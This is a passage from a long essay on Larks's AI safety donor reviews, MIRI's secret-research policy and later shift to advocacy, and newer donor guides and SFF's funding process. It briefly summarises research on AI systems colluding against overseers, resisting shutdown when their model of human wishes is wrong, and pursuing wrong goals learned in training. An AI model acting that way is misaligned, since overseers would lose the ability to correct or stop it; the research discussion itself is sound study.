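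Larks later looked for evidence beyond his own reading. For the 2020 edition he used citation counts by Riedel and Deibel, which ranked MIRI third in technical AI safety for 2016 to 2020. In 2021 he asked the organisations which group other than themselves they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individual researchers, was the clear winner. He noted that well-known groups had an advantage in such a poll, and that some respondents may have hoped for a grant from the fund.

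His view of whom to fund also changed. In 2016 he preferred organisations to individual researchers, partly because this kept organisations accountable. By 2018 he planned to pay some individuals for useful work they had already done. In 2019 he planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, because it gave small donors access to projects they couldn't otherwise support. Many of the best large organisations already had enough money, so ranking them was becoming less useful to someone giving a few hundred dollars.

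### Conflicts of interest and coded conclusions

Larks took a strict view of conflicts of interest and disclosed his own. In 2016 he found Open Philanthropy's disclosures about its MIRI review "painful to read", and thought analysts should not live with the people they assess. That year he disclosed that he had interned at the Singularity Institute, had once applied to FHI, and had friends at many of the groups he covered. In 2017 he suggested that readers worried about bias should give extra weight to GCRI, where he had no friends, though he also knew less about it.

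Larks declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 because he had conflicts of interest with both. By 2021 he had many conflicts, some of which he could not disclose, so he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. This was honest, but readers could not correct for any particular bias.

Larks relied mainly on public information because he thought inside information favours an assessor's friends and he wanted readers to be able to verify what he wrote. But in 2018 GCRI told him things that he couldn't disclose and that may have affected his conclusion. In 2021 he considered the Long-Term Future Fund's public reporting weak, but he gave to it because what it had shown him privately was adequate. The organisations also had some control over what he published. He sent them drafts of their own sections, and when FHI asked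 to be left out in 2017, he did not say whether it was a good place to give.

Larks ended each review with his own giving decisions, written in a code that replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV". He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his. In 2021 he added that he was only reporting where he was donating, not making a recommendation.

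The code probably made some readers think for themselves. But a donor in a hurry could read in the 2019 review that MIRI's work was hard to replace and that Larks had long been impressed by it, without learning that he had stopped giving. The review discussed the problem of secrecy in plain English, so a careful reader would have had some warning.

### Papers, outreach and the next dollar

Larks said he concentrated on papers because they are much easier to measure than outreach, and because nobody can tell which organisation deserves the credit when interest in AI safety grows. He was also wary of crediting CSER for its workshops, since a good workshop should lead to papers he could judge directly. He chose not to evaluate the Center for Applied Rationality in 2016 because he didn't know how to assess it and preferred saying nothing to doing it badly.

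His other reason was that he expected progress on AI safety to come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. He argued that governments usually follow expert opinion on technical subjects, and that a campaign for regulation could turn researchers against safety, much as climate change had become a fight between two camps. He thought policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation". A donor who believed in public campaigns would therefore have to reject part of the reasoning behind his results, rather than just add those campaigns to them.

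Larks found secret research harder to deal with. Donors who fund people who say their work is important but must stay private invite fraud, but refusing to fund them encourages researchers to publish dangerous results to get funding. He described this dilemma in several editions and did not solve it.

His comparison of output with budget also measured what a charity produced per dollar on average, while a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would produce. In the first two editions, Larks said he would adjust for this afterwards. Asking the charities didn't help, because in 2016 none of those he asked to review his draft said it wasn't looking for more donations.

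Open Philanthropy had tried to answer the question by asking MIRI for work by its newer researchers. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake. Companies sometimes buy growth to hide the decline of their main business, and a charity could do the same by hiring productive newcomers while its older staff achieved less. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the average is a better guide to what a new gift will do.

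In practice, Larks decided where the next dollar should go mostly by ruling organisations out. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent work that small donors could not meaningfully support, and that FHI needed talented people more than money. He also criticised Open Philanthropy for covering only about half of some charities' funding needs. He argued that at best this made the charity spend money on fundraising and other donors spend time on research, and at worst it left good projects unfunded.

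### One reader's judgement

Larks did not generally check the proofs in the papers he reviewed, and often said when he couldn't follow one. He saw that this was awkward, because he valued technical papers most but, as a non-expert, found strategy essays much easier to judge. Several people, including Gregory Lewis and Jess Riedel, read his drafts, which gave him some protection against plain mistakes.

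He was also reluctant to criticise bad research in public. He thought a lot of poor work was appearing and that peer review did little to stop it, but he mostly followed the custom of ignoring such work. If a paper was missing from his review, readers could not tell whether he thought it was worthless or had run out of time. He recognised the drawback of this silence. More than once, he had learned only by chance that someone he respected thought work he admired was very bad, and had persuasive arguments for that view.

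Alex Flint, who had read drafts of the first two editions, discussed the difficulty of judging research in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He admired the review and approved of Larks's refusal to count papers or rely on any other simple measure. But he suspected that the papers varied hugely in "depth", by which he meant how far they advanced people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and he had no quick way to tell which ones had it. He thought it was extremely difficult, even with years of hindsight, to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had really mattered. If he was right, Larks's conclusions depended on hundreds of judgements that could easily be wrong because they were made within months of publication.

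Flint disagreed more sharply with what Larks called the research flywheel. In this model, researchers find interesting problems, which attracts new people to the field. Solving some of those problems brings prestige and attracts more people, and the process repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong". He compared a research field to a company or a large body of computer code, where growth usually makes important work harder because most people can't ignore the mess building up around them. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted people to aim for depth and treat growth as an unfortunate necessity.

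A commenter called Linda thought Flint exaggerated the danger. Someone at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, so the amount of noise in it didn't affect him. She thought the pressure to publish constantly was the main thing keeping academics from deep work. Flint replied that he was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, and objected only to drawing people in with prestige.

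Linda's point also applies to donors who follow Larks's method. If a group spent three years on one difficult result and published nothing until the end, Larks would find no papers from it in two of his three reviews, while a group that published a minor paper every year would have one in each review.

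## Larks's verdicts on MIRI from 2016 to 2021

In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, which left Larks with no good way to review it. He had donated to MIRI for many years, but in his 2018 and 2019 reviews he wrote that he could not donate. By the 2021 review, MIRI had enough money for about five years and was not holding a fundraiser.

The table shows how much MIRI spent in each year Larks reviewed, alongside spending by CHAI and the much smaller GCRI, which he often compared with MIRI.

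| Year | MIRI's spending | MIRI's reserves | CHAI's spending | GCRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | – | – | $170,000 |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | – | – | $117,000 |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | 1.5 years | $1.45 million | $140,000 |
| 2019 | $6.0 million | 1.4 years | $2.0 million | $250,000 |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | 2.1 years | $1.65 million | $300,000 |
| 2021 | about $7.5 million | 5.2 years | $1.25 million | $415,000 |

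Larks did not calculate reserves in the first two reviews, and the 2018 figure is MIRI's own.

### 2016: somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI

Larks's first review came out in December 2016 and covered that year's work, though it had 2017 in its title. Larks thought very highly of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a result that none of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had seen.

The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain distant digit of pi is a 7. If a computer keeps pricing such tickets at 20 cents for different digits, a trader can keep selling them and gain an average of about 10 cents on each. MIRI's method requires prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. Larks called the paper very impressive because so many desirable and sometimes surprising properties follow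 from this requirement.

He also praised a paper by Andrew Critch about programs that reason about each other. In the kind of game it considers, each of two programs gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, even though the reasoning looks circular. Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs that can't search for ever. Larks thought this was a substantive step. He also thought it revealed a danger, because unfriendly AIs might cooperate with each other when people tried to get useful work out of them by setting them against each other.

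He thought less of some other work. One paper described human values as concepts that people build up from simpler experiences, such as pain and hunger. Larks liked the idea but doubted that it would lead to the right model. He also thought MIRI's new plan to do more machine learning might be a mistake, because mainstream researchers could do that work and MIRI had less expertise in it. Open Philanthropy had counted the same plan in MIRI's favour, but Larks cared more about whether anyone else would do the research, so he preferred MIRI to stay with its unusual mathematics.

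Larks also complained that MIRI was paying Yudkowsky to write about AI risk for the site of Arbital, a start-up that published explanations of mathematics. Yudkowsky advised Arbital and owned part of it. A year later Larks called this arrangement a clear conflict of interest. By then Arbital seemed to have failed, as Larks had expected.

Larks picked five papers as the most valuable of 2016. MIRI wrote two of them, one on logical induction and one on Löb's theorem, and contributed to a third. FHI worked with DeepMind on another, about AI systems that people can safely interrupt. FHI spent about $1.4 million that year, so its budget was similar to MIRI's.

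Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, because it dealt more directly with the problem. He thought people might well build general AI in a way that made MIRI's mathematics irrelevant, for instance by adding enough layers to a neural network. But if MIRI was right about what the problem required, he thought its work was more vital than FHI's and almost nobody else would do it. He gave somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, and a smaller amount to GCRI.

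### 2017: a long shot that nobody else would take

Larks had fewer groups to choose from in December 2017. FHI asked him not to assess it, and CHAI told him it had enough money for the time being. So when he gave to MIRI that year, he was not choosing it over these two groups, which later looked like its strongest rivals.

Larks was less impressed by MIRI's papers than in 2016. Several mainly gave clearer explanations of results MIRI had already published. He valued this because the original logical induction paper was hard to follow, but he valued new results more. Another paper, by Vanessa Kosoy, took a different approach to logical uncertainty. Larks thought it seemed impressive but admitted that he didn't really understand it.

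Larks wrote more about a paper in which Critch asked how an AI should serve two people with different beliefs. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%, and the AI begins by giving their wishes equal weight. If it rains, the AI gives Alice's wishes four times the weight of Bob's from then on. Critch had shown that such arrangements are efficient if both people judge the deal by their present beliefs. Larks thought this result was a reason to reject that assumption. He would want the AI to use what it learned to serve his values better, not to ignore him because he had been wrong.

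Kosoy replied in the comments that the arrangement works like a bet. If Alice and Bob disagree about how many planets orbit a nearby star, each will gladly accept an AI that favours whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to win. This explains why both would agree, but it doesn't quite answer Larks's objection, since the loser will still end up with an AI that gives them little weight.

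Ryan Carey, another MIRI author, also defended his paper there. Some researchers hoped that an AI trying to learn what people want would let them switch it off, because it would take the command as evidence of their wishes. Carey showed how this could fail if the programmers had described the possible wishes wrongly. Larks objected that the people in Carey's examples chose the wrong action less than 1% of the time, so the AI ought to treat a shutdown command as very strong evidence. Carey replied that this was more or less his point, since an AI can learn only about the possibilities its designers have included, however good the evidence. He conceded that he could have presented the argument better.

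When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of the year, it pointed him to research notes on a website. He decided to wait for finished papers. Judged by papers alone, 2017 looked weaker than 2016, but a reader who counted the notes might conclude that MIRI's research was speeding up. Larks worried that if MIRI continued this way, outsiders would find its valuable work harder and harder to judge.

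He also refused to credit MIRI twice for logical induction. Open Philanthropy had made its much larger grant that year mainly because one reviewer admired the same paper. Larks and Open Philanthropy were largely praising one result, so a donor should not have treated their good opinions of MIRI as two separate pieces of evidence.

At the end of the review, Larks described MIRI's work as "a long-shot bet" that its particular view of the situation was correct, but he thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if it was. He thought research closer to ordinary AI was more likely to be relevant, but that other people would probably do a good part of it anyway.

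This is a sensible way to think about a donation, but Larks did not say how long the odds were. A one-in-five chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance are both long shots, yet the first makes MIRI look 200 times better than the second. And when nobody else does a kind of research, other researchers may have overlooked it, or they may have considered it and found it unpromising. Karnofsky had suspected in 2012 that the Institute's theory would prove irrelevant, and Larks accepted much of that risk and donated anyway.

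He made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a group that studies how soon advanced AI might arrive. He liked GCRI because it produced so much on about a sixteenth of MIRI's budget.

### 2018: MIRI stops publishing most of its results

Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless someone there explicitly decides to release them. MIRI expected to release results mainly when it saw a particular benefit to safety.

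MIRI worried that if it published a precise explanation of how an intelligent program could work, a company that cared less about safety could use it to build powerful AI sooner. Such an explanation would teach people something about how to make the program safe, but possibly also something about how to build it. MIRI also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to publish.

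Larks had known that MIRI was planning some secret research, but about a year earlier he had understood that it would mostly be in addition to the existing programmes. He was surprised to learn that nearly all of those programmes would become private. But he knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it had never come out, and he wondered whether people there had forgotten it.

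Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few pieces that mostly explained its thinking. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had written a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A robot planning to repair itself is such an agent because it is one of the objects in its own plan, whereas a chess program is outside its game. Larks found the series very intuitive, but thought it contained little new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

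In another piece, Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, who hoped to build a capable and safe AI by combining many copies of a weaker one, then repeating the process with the result. Yudkowsky objected that each round might lose a little of what made the weaker AI safe, and that these losses would compound. If each round preserved 99% of the safety, only about 37% would remain after a hundred rounds. He also thought the method would need too much human input to be practical. Larks found the exchange interesting but not clear enough.

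### The argument over secret research

Larks wrote that he found the policy "very awkward to deal with", and he discussed both sides at length. He worried that researchers might publish harmful results to win donations, and that people who expect to publish everything may avoid risky subjects altogether, much as businesspeople have learned not to put sensitive information in emails. He was not sure that any other group would do much better than MIRI if making AI safe required secret research.

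However, a group with important secrets looks the same to a donor as a group with nothing to show. Larks suggested that researchers might not publish because they had failed to produce anything good enough, enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or were doing something bad and wanted to hide it. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But he thought history had many examples of talented people who shut themselves away and spent years on something pointless.

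He also thought secrecy could harm the rest of the field. If MIRI hid its best work, AI safety would look less productive than it was, and capable people might choose to work on something else.

Larks considered several possible solutions. Donors could trust MIRI if its staff had impeccable morals and followed rules that the donors understood and shared. He did not think this was true of MIRI, though he said the same of many other organisations. Donors might also hope that an employee would report wrongdoing without giving away dangerous research.

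His most practical suggestion was that a few major donors should read the private research and tell everyone else whether it deserved support. He joked that MIRI might already have arranged this and kept it secret from him. Small donors would then have to trust the large donors instead of MIRI, which might be easier because large donors have less reason to flatter the research and would lose their own money if they were wrong. But this would work only if the large donors could follow the mathematics and small donors knew enough about them to trust their judgement. Open Philanthropy had done something fairly similar in 2017, when it relied on a reviewer it would not name, but that reviewer was assessing a published paper that other people could read for themselves.

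Larks had admired MIRI's work for years and still called it groundbreaking in 2018. But much of the money would now go to programmes that MIRI had started in 2017 and never described in detail. Logical induction came from the kind of research MIRI used to do, so it was only a weak reason to trust that the new programmes would succeed.

### Whether Larks stopped giving

In the coded conclusion of his 2018 review, Larks said he had donated to MIRI consistently for many years because its work was so hard to replace, but could not "in good faith" do so that year because of its lack of disclosure. He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other group, except perhaps FHI.

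MIRI's reserves can't have been decisive, because they covered about 18 months of spending and Larks gave to CHAI, which had about two years. A reader also pointed out that a charity with twelve months of reserves and one fundraiser a year would come close to bankruptcy every December. Larks agreed that 18 months might be a fairer standard.

His opinion of MIRI's abilities does not seem to have fallen either, and he thanked its staff for the time they had spent helping him understand their work. But he could no longer read most of their research. In 2017 he had been willing to bet on research that would probably not matter, because he could at least read some of it and judge whether it was good.

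As a result, he gave to CHAI, which he had reviewed in detail for the first time that year. The quality and amount of its work impressed him. CHAI tried to design AI systems that learn what people want from their behavior, and its researchers published constantly. He also gave to GCRI again. He thought FHI's research was excellent, but FHI needed the money for a researcher's entire contract before hiring them, which made it more expensive to support. FHI published its research but told Larks little about its finances and had not answered his emails about donations. MIRI, by contrast, explained its finances but not its research.

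Larks's 2019 conclusion repeats his 2018 explanation for not giving to MIRI almost word for word, including the statement that he had donated consistently for many years. He first decided against giving to MIRI in 2018 and did so again in 2019, though someone who read only the later review might think he had given in 2018 and was just then stopping. He said his opinion of the policy had not changed significantly.

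### 2019: what outsiders could still check

Larks thought MIRI did publish an excellent paper in 2019, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, on AI systems that come to pursue the wrong goal during training. It did not change his decision, because he could see that some people connected with MIRI were doing good work but could not tell whether this work was typical of what MIRI was spending $6 million a year on.

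MIRI reported that its research had gone more slowly than it expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought the differences between charities' descriptions of their own progress came mostly from how optimistic or pushy the writers were. If he was right, this was fair to a charity that had admitted to a poor year. But he was also setting aside one of the few things MIRI could tell him about its private research.

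Larks found one piece of evidence that isolation might be doing harm. MIRI had developed functional decision theory, which says that people should choose as if they were deciding what everyone who reasons in the same way will do. If you and an exact copy of yourself must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, the theory tells you to cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice. Two academic philosophers criticised the theory in 2019. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, had reviewed a paper on it for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper.

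Larks thought most of the philosophers' objections to the theory were misplaced, which he counted in MIRI's favour. But they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking. Schwarz, for example, argued that the new theory might be a special case of an older theory as some philosophers understood it, and that MIRI should have discussed this. Larks suspected that MIRI's secrecy had worsened its isolation. MIRI asked him to mention that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted another of its papers on the subject. This was a fair answer to the suggestion that philosophers didn't take MIRI seriously, though it concerned work that MIRI had been willing to publish.

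He also praised the workshops MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality for computer scientists who might want to work on AI risk. Several organisations had hired attendees. He had no first-hand experience of the workshops, but an outsider could at least ask attendees about them, unlike with the research.

In the comments under the review, a reader calculated that $6 million for 18 staff was about $333,000 each, and asked why spending had risen so quickly since 2018. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it now had 30 staff, about twice as many as in 2017, and had added eight of them in 2019. MIRI would probably spend between $5.5 million and $6 million that year, the officer said.

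The reader then estimated that MIRI would pay about $182,000 per employee in 2020. The chief operating officer explained that this was too high because the total included future hires, interns and contractors. Without these, the reader's estimate fell to about $142,000, which the officer accepted as reasonably good. The reader also asked about the $800,000 that MIRI had set aside for the general cost of doing business, and learned that just over half was for rent.

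This was more detail than most small donors get from a charity. It showed that MIRI's spending per person was not extraordinary, but nobody could do a similar calculation for what those 30 people had discovered.

### 2020: MIRI abandons its main private research

By 2020 Larks was judging MIRI mostly by what its researchers chose to post on forums. He picked out three posts. Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe AI on whether each would work and whether a less careful developer could overtake one who used it. Larks thought this post did a great job and had never seen one like it. Garrabrant proposed a new way to describe what counts as an agent. Demski argued for a kind of probability theory in which people can change their minds by thinking as well as by observing something new, which Larks enjoyed reading but was not sure he agreed with.

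Larks again said that MIRI's secrecy made the organisation very difficult for him to evaluate, though he thought there were strong arguments for being secretive. CHAI ranked one place above MIRI in the citation counts he used that year, despite spending less than a third as much from 2018 to 2020. But citations cannot measure private research, and they probably favour work that resembles what other academics are doing.

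MIRI's spending rose to $7.5 million in 2020, more than it had planned, while most of the other groups spent less because of the pandemic. It had paid for places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together. It had $13.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for about two years. It was not holding a formal fundraiser but still welcomed donations.

After Larks published the review, MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 was not making enough progress, that it planned to change direction, and that some of its staff would leave. Larks added a note about this on 25 December, a few days after publication, but said that he had not had time to take in the news and that it wasn't clear how much MIRI would disclose about what it did next.

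The Long-Term Future Fund, to which Larks had planned to give in 2019, granted MIRI $100,000 in 2020, about 7% of its total of roughly $1.5 million. Some small donors therefore supported MIRI without choosing it, even if they had avoided giving to it directly because of its secrecy. Larks criticised the fund for giving so much to large organisations, because he thought many donors could assess those themselves and wanted the fund to find small projects they couldn't reach. This criticism is less persuasive for MIRI than for other large groups, since he had been saying for two years that outsiders could not assess it.

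### 2021: a disappointment and five years of money

A year later Larks reported that MIRI was winding down the secret research it had started in 2017, and that most of its engineers had left. This did not significantly change his opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for that research.

The outcome partly supports Larks's decision to stop giving. MIRI spent about $13.5 million in 2019 and 2020, part of it on research that no outsider could check and that MIRI then abandoned. Donors learned this only when MIRI announced it. But good research projects often fail, and this one might have failed even if MIRI had published everything. The announcement also counts against the most suspicious explanation Larks had considered in 2018, because a group trying to deceive its donors would have had little reason to tell them that the work had been a disappointment.

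Larks still thought Garrabrant's work that year was excellent. It offered a new way to work out which events come before others from their statistical relationships, without first drawing a diagram of what causes what. Larks said this felt "a bit like cheating".

Larks was more puzzled by a discussion in which Yudkowsky, who was very pessimistic about AI, wished for a secret team of about five good machine learning researchers to try ideas that would probably fail. He asked whether MIRI wasn't already such a team. The question was reasonable, since MIRI had spent much of the previous four years on private research.

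MIRI's finances had changed more than its research. Large cryptocurrency gifts had raised its cash and pledges to about $30 million, and it planned to spend about $6 million in 2022. Larks estimated that it had 5.2 years of reserves. CHAI had about 6.2 years, because it had spent much less than planned during the pandemic, and GCRI had 1.7. FHI's university had temporarily stopped it from fundraising for reasons Larks did not know, but he still linked to FHI's donation page.

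In 2021, MIRI and CHAI both had several times the reserves they needed by the 18-month standard Larks had used since 2019. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year. Larks had often warned that large reserves free a charity from having to convince donors, and a reader had pointed out in 2019 that they also reduce the pressure to produce quick results that merely look impressive. Both effects applied to MIRI, which could work on something difficult for years without publishing, while small donors who disliked its secrecy could no longer put much pressure on it by withholding their money.

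## Donor guides since 2022, after MIRI turned to public advocacy

On 30 August 2022, Larks announced that he would not write a seventh review. He explained in *Larks's Quick takes* (Larks 2022) that the reviews took a lot of time, that he was busy, and that he now had many conflicts of interest. He had written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and he no longer worried about losing touch with it. He announced the decision in case somebody else wanted to take over.

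He also doubted that such a review was still much use to small donors, because large funders had far more money for AI safety than when he began. These funders included Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then giving away large sums. If they supported a large organisation, a small gift would almost entirely replace money they would otherwise have given, so it hardly mattered which such organisation the donor chose. If they had rejected a large organisation, a donor who supported it anyway was quite likely to be wrong. Larks doubted he could help anyone with small organisations the large funders had never heard of either.

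### Whether the argument fits MIRI

Large funders supported MIRI, but small gifts did not displace Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, which was a fixed sum. A simpler reason not to give to MIRI in 2022 was that it had held about five years of reserves a few months earlier, so an extra $1,000 would probably have stayed in its investments for a long time.

Large funders can also fail. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three months after Larks's post, and groups that had counted on its money had to look for other funding.

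By 2025 MIRI's reserves had fallen, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was matching up to $1.6 million in gifts, so a gift could bring in other funding instead of displacing it. But a gift brings in extra money only if other donors would have left part of the match unclaimed. For example, a $10,000 gift brings in another $10,000 if everyone else gives $1.59 million, but nothing if they give $1.7 million. MIRI secured the whole match, so some donors probably added only their own money.

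Larks's advice about rejected organisations is hard to apply to MIRI because its large funders behaved differently from each other. Open Philanthropy gave most of its support before MIRI changed its strategy, while SFF offered its match afterwards. This timing doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of the new strategy, since a funder might stop giving because a charity already has plenty of money.

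Funders may also decline to give for legal or political reasons. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, billionaires had funded most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, could not accept certain kinds of institutional money and needed small donors. This is a better argument for giving to a candidate than to MIRI, which can take money from foundations.

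Two readers thought the reviews were still worth writing. Nuño Sempere suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, since there were so few thorough investigations of the whole field. He thought most of a review's value could now come from changing minds at Open Philanthropy and FTX. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions about AI safety, but he accepted that Larks's time had also become more valuable.

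Sempere had a good point, since a review that redirected one grant of $500,000 would move as much money as one that redirected a thousand gifts of $500. But small donors, unlike large funders, don't have staff who can investigate charities for them. No one seems to have taken over the series in the form Larks gave it.

### From mathematics to a draft treaty

MIRI wrote in its end-of-year update for 2024 that it began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving into communications and governance in 2023. It had concluded that AI safety research, including its own, had gone far too slowly. It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI.

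MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had funded its mathematical work would also fund public advocacy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical. If fundraising proved harder, MIRI expected to have to cut back its plans drastically.

By late 2025 MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The team had spent much of the year on a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that companies must not build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. The governance team studied how governments could stop companies from doing so, including whether anyone could monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI. It also helped draft an international treaty. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian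 House of Commons.

For 2026, MIRI projected spending of about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research figure included most of its governance work, so donors who remember MIRI's work on logical induction could mistake it for spending on technical research. MIRI still supported only a small amount of technical work on AI safety.

### What a count of papers would miss

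Larks could have counted the governance team's papers, but the count would have been a poor measure of the team's work. A draft treaty is useful if governments adopt something like it, and they may do so without citing anyone. The count would also have left out private meetings with legislators. Larks thought that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good, so he would have had to settle whether such outreach helps before giving MIRI credit for reaching more people.

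The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its authors' interviews drew millions of views. MIRI said that media coverage was not the goal, and that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. It reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI also wanted to hire somebody to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked, but it had not yet filled that job when donors in 2025 were paying to expand the campaign.

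More signs of influence appeared in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credited the book with convincing Representative Greg Casar that AI could threaten human survival. He also quoted Soares, who said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that a Washington meeting planned with one representative had grown to about six, who asked questions as basic as how much time was left.

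The meeting took place soon after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, making AI risk a major news story. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, which was roughly the book's first year in print. The news probably did far more than the book to raise public concern. MIRI may still have mattered a good deal, because it had spent that year preparing people and proposals for when lawmakers wanted them. But the lawmakers might have found other advisers, and it is unclear from these accounts how much MIRI's preparation added.

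### Mowshowitz's guide for 2025

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, also publishes a long guide for donors. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) stated his confidence in each charity and estimated how much money it could use, but didn't rank the charities. He rated MIRI high on both confidence and funding need. High confidence meant he knew enough to be sure the charity was at least a good choice, and high funding need meant it could probably make good use of more than $2 million.

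He thought MIRI had accomplished a lot and called the book at least a modest success on its own terms. He believed strongly that people should fund MIRI to work as it thought best, even when he disagreed with its approach. But he told readers to give to it "if and only if this aligns with your model and preferences". He also advised donors not to fund any political advocacy group whose policies they thought bad or whose methods they thought ineffective, whatever his own opinion.

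Mowshowitz vouched for the organisation but left readers to decide whether an international halt is desirable and whether MIRI can make one more likely. The rating is therefore of limited help to donors who are undecided about MIRI's strategy.

He also gave "high" confidence to 16 of the 28 organisations in his sections on public education and non-technical research, on pausing AI, and on AI policy. He left out groups he considered poor choices, so readers couldn't tell them from groups he had never examined. He warned that he hadn't had time to investigate every promising applicant properly, and parts of the guide look rushed. For example, he labelled one group "medium" confidence, but the text below the label said he had lowered it to "low".

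His first choice across all causes was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He disclosed that he had long-standing relationships with everyone involved and sat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's former parent organisation.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Larks about how much weight donors should give to the effect of an additional dollar. Suppose one charity pays for its best project first and asks donors to fund the extras, while another pays for the extras and warns that its best project will close without donations. A donor who considers only the effect of an additional gift will give to the second charity, rewarding it for putting its best work at risk. Mowshowitz thought donors should sometimes fund a charity's core work even when someone else might have funded it, and should reward people for what they have already achieved.

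MIRI does well by this standard, since it was writing about the danger long before most other groups. But much of its record is in mathematics. Giving to reward that work may be reasonable, but the work isn't strong evidence that MIRI will be good at persuading Congress.

Mowshowitz's guide also had entries for donors who mainly valued the mathematics. One was for CORAL, a small group that Kosoy, whose papers Larks had reviewed, now runs with Alex Appel. MIRI used to fund their research, but after its change of strategy they had to raise their own money. Another entry was a funding request for Sam Eisenstat and a colleague, who were still doing research at MIRI. Mowshowitz had high confidence in both projects, though he admitted he had not found time to study CORAL's theory in depth.

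Mowshowitz also advised donors to use knowledge that large funders lack. A donor who has seen a little-known researcher do excellent work can fund something that nobody else would. This partly answers Larks, who could not help people find unknown groups but did not deny that some donors might already know of one. Mowshowitz thought people giving small amounts should spend only as much time on the choice as the money justified, and he considered funds that pass donations on to other groups a reasonable option for them.

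### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Mowshowitz had learned about many of these organisations as a recommender for SFF in 2021, 2024 and 2025, a role he held again in 2026. Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute in 2011, provides the fund's money. Mowshowitz wrote that Tallinn created the fund largely so that others would decide on donations, which would give people less reason to treat every conversation with him as a chance to raise money.

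The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that SFF gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, or roughly $390,000 per grant. SFF's matching offer to MIRI was about four times the average grant. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave around $400 million for AI safety that year. Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so MIRI's call for an international halt fits them well.

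SFF divides its money by a method called the S-process, which Mowshowitz (2026) described in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Each participant draws a curve for every organisation, showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The participants then take turns giving to the organisation where, by their own curves, the next dollar would be most valuable.

For example, suppose a recommender has $2 million to allocate. The recommender values the first dollar to MIRI at 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching 5 points at $1 million. Every dollar to another group is worth 7 points. MIRI gets $600,000, because at that amount the value of another dollar to MIRI has fallen to 7 points, and the other group gets the remaining $1.4 million.

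Now suppose small donors have already given MIRI $200,000. If the recommender accounts for this, MIRI needs only $400,000 to reach the same point, and the other group gets $200,000 more. The small donors have in effect funded the other group, which is the displacement Larks described.

SFF's recommenders have little time for each charity. They are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 more than 200 applications remained after a first filter, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more, but still felt badly short of time. By comparison, Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research alone for Open Philanthropy's 2016 review.

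MIRI's match therefore shows that some well-informed people thought it worth funding, but they are unlikely to have examined it as closely as Open Philanthropy did. The match and Mowshowitz's high rating are also not two independent opinions, because he drew on the 2025 SFF round for his guide. He did not say in his entry on MIRI whether he had recommended money for it in that round. Tallinn's support for MIRI also dates from when it was called the Singularity Institute.

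### The 2026 giving season

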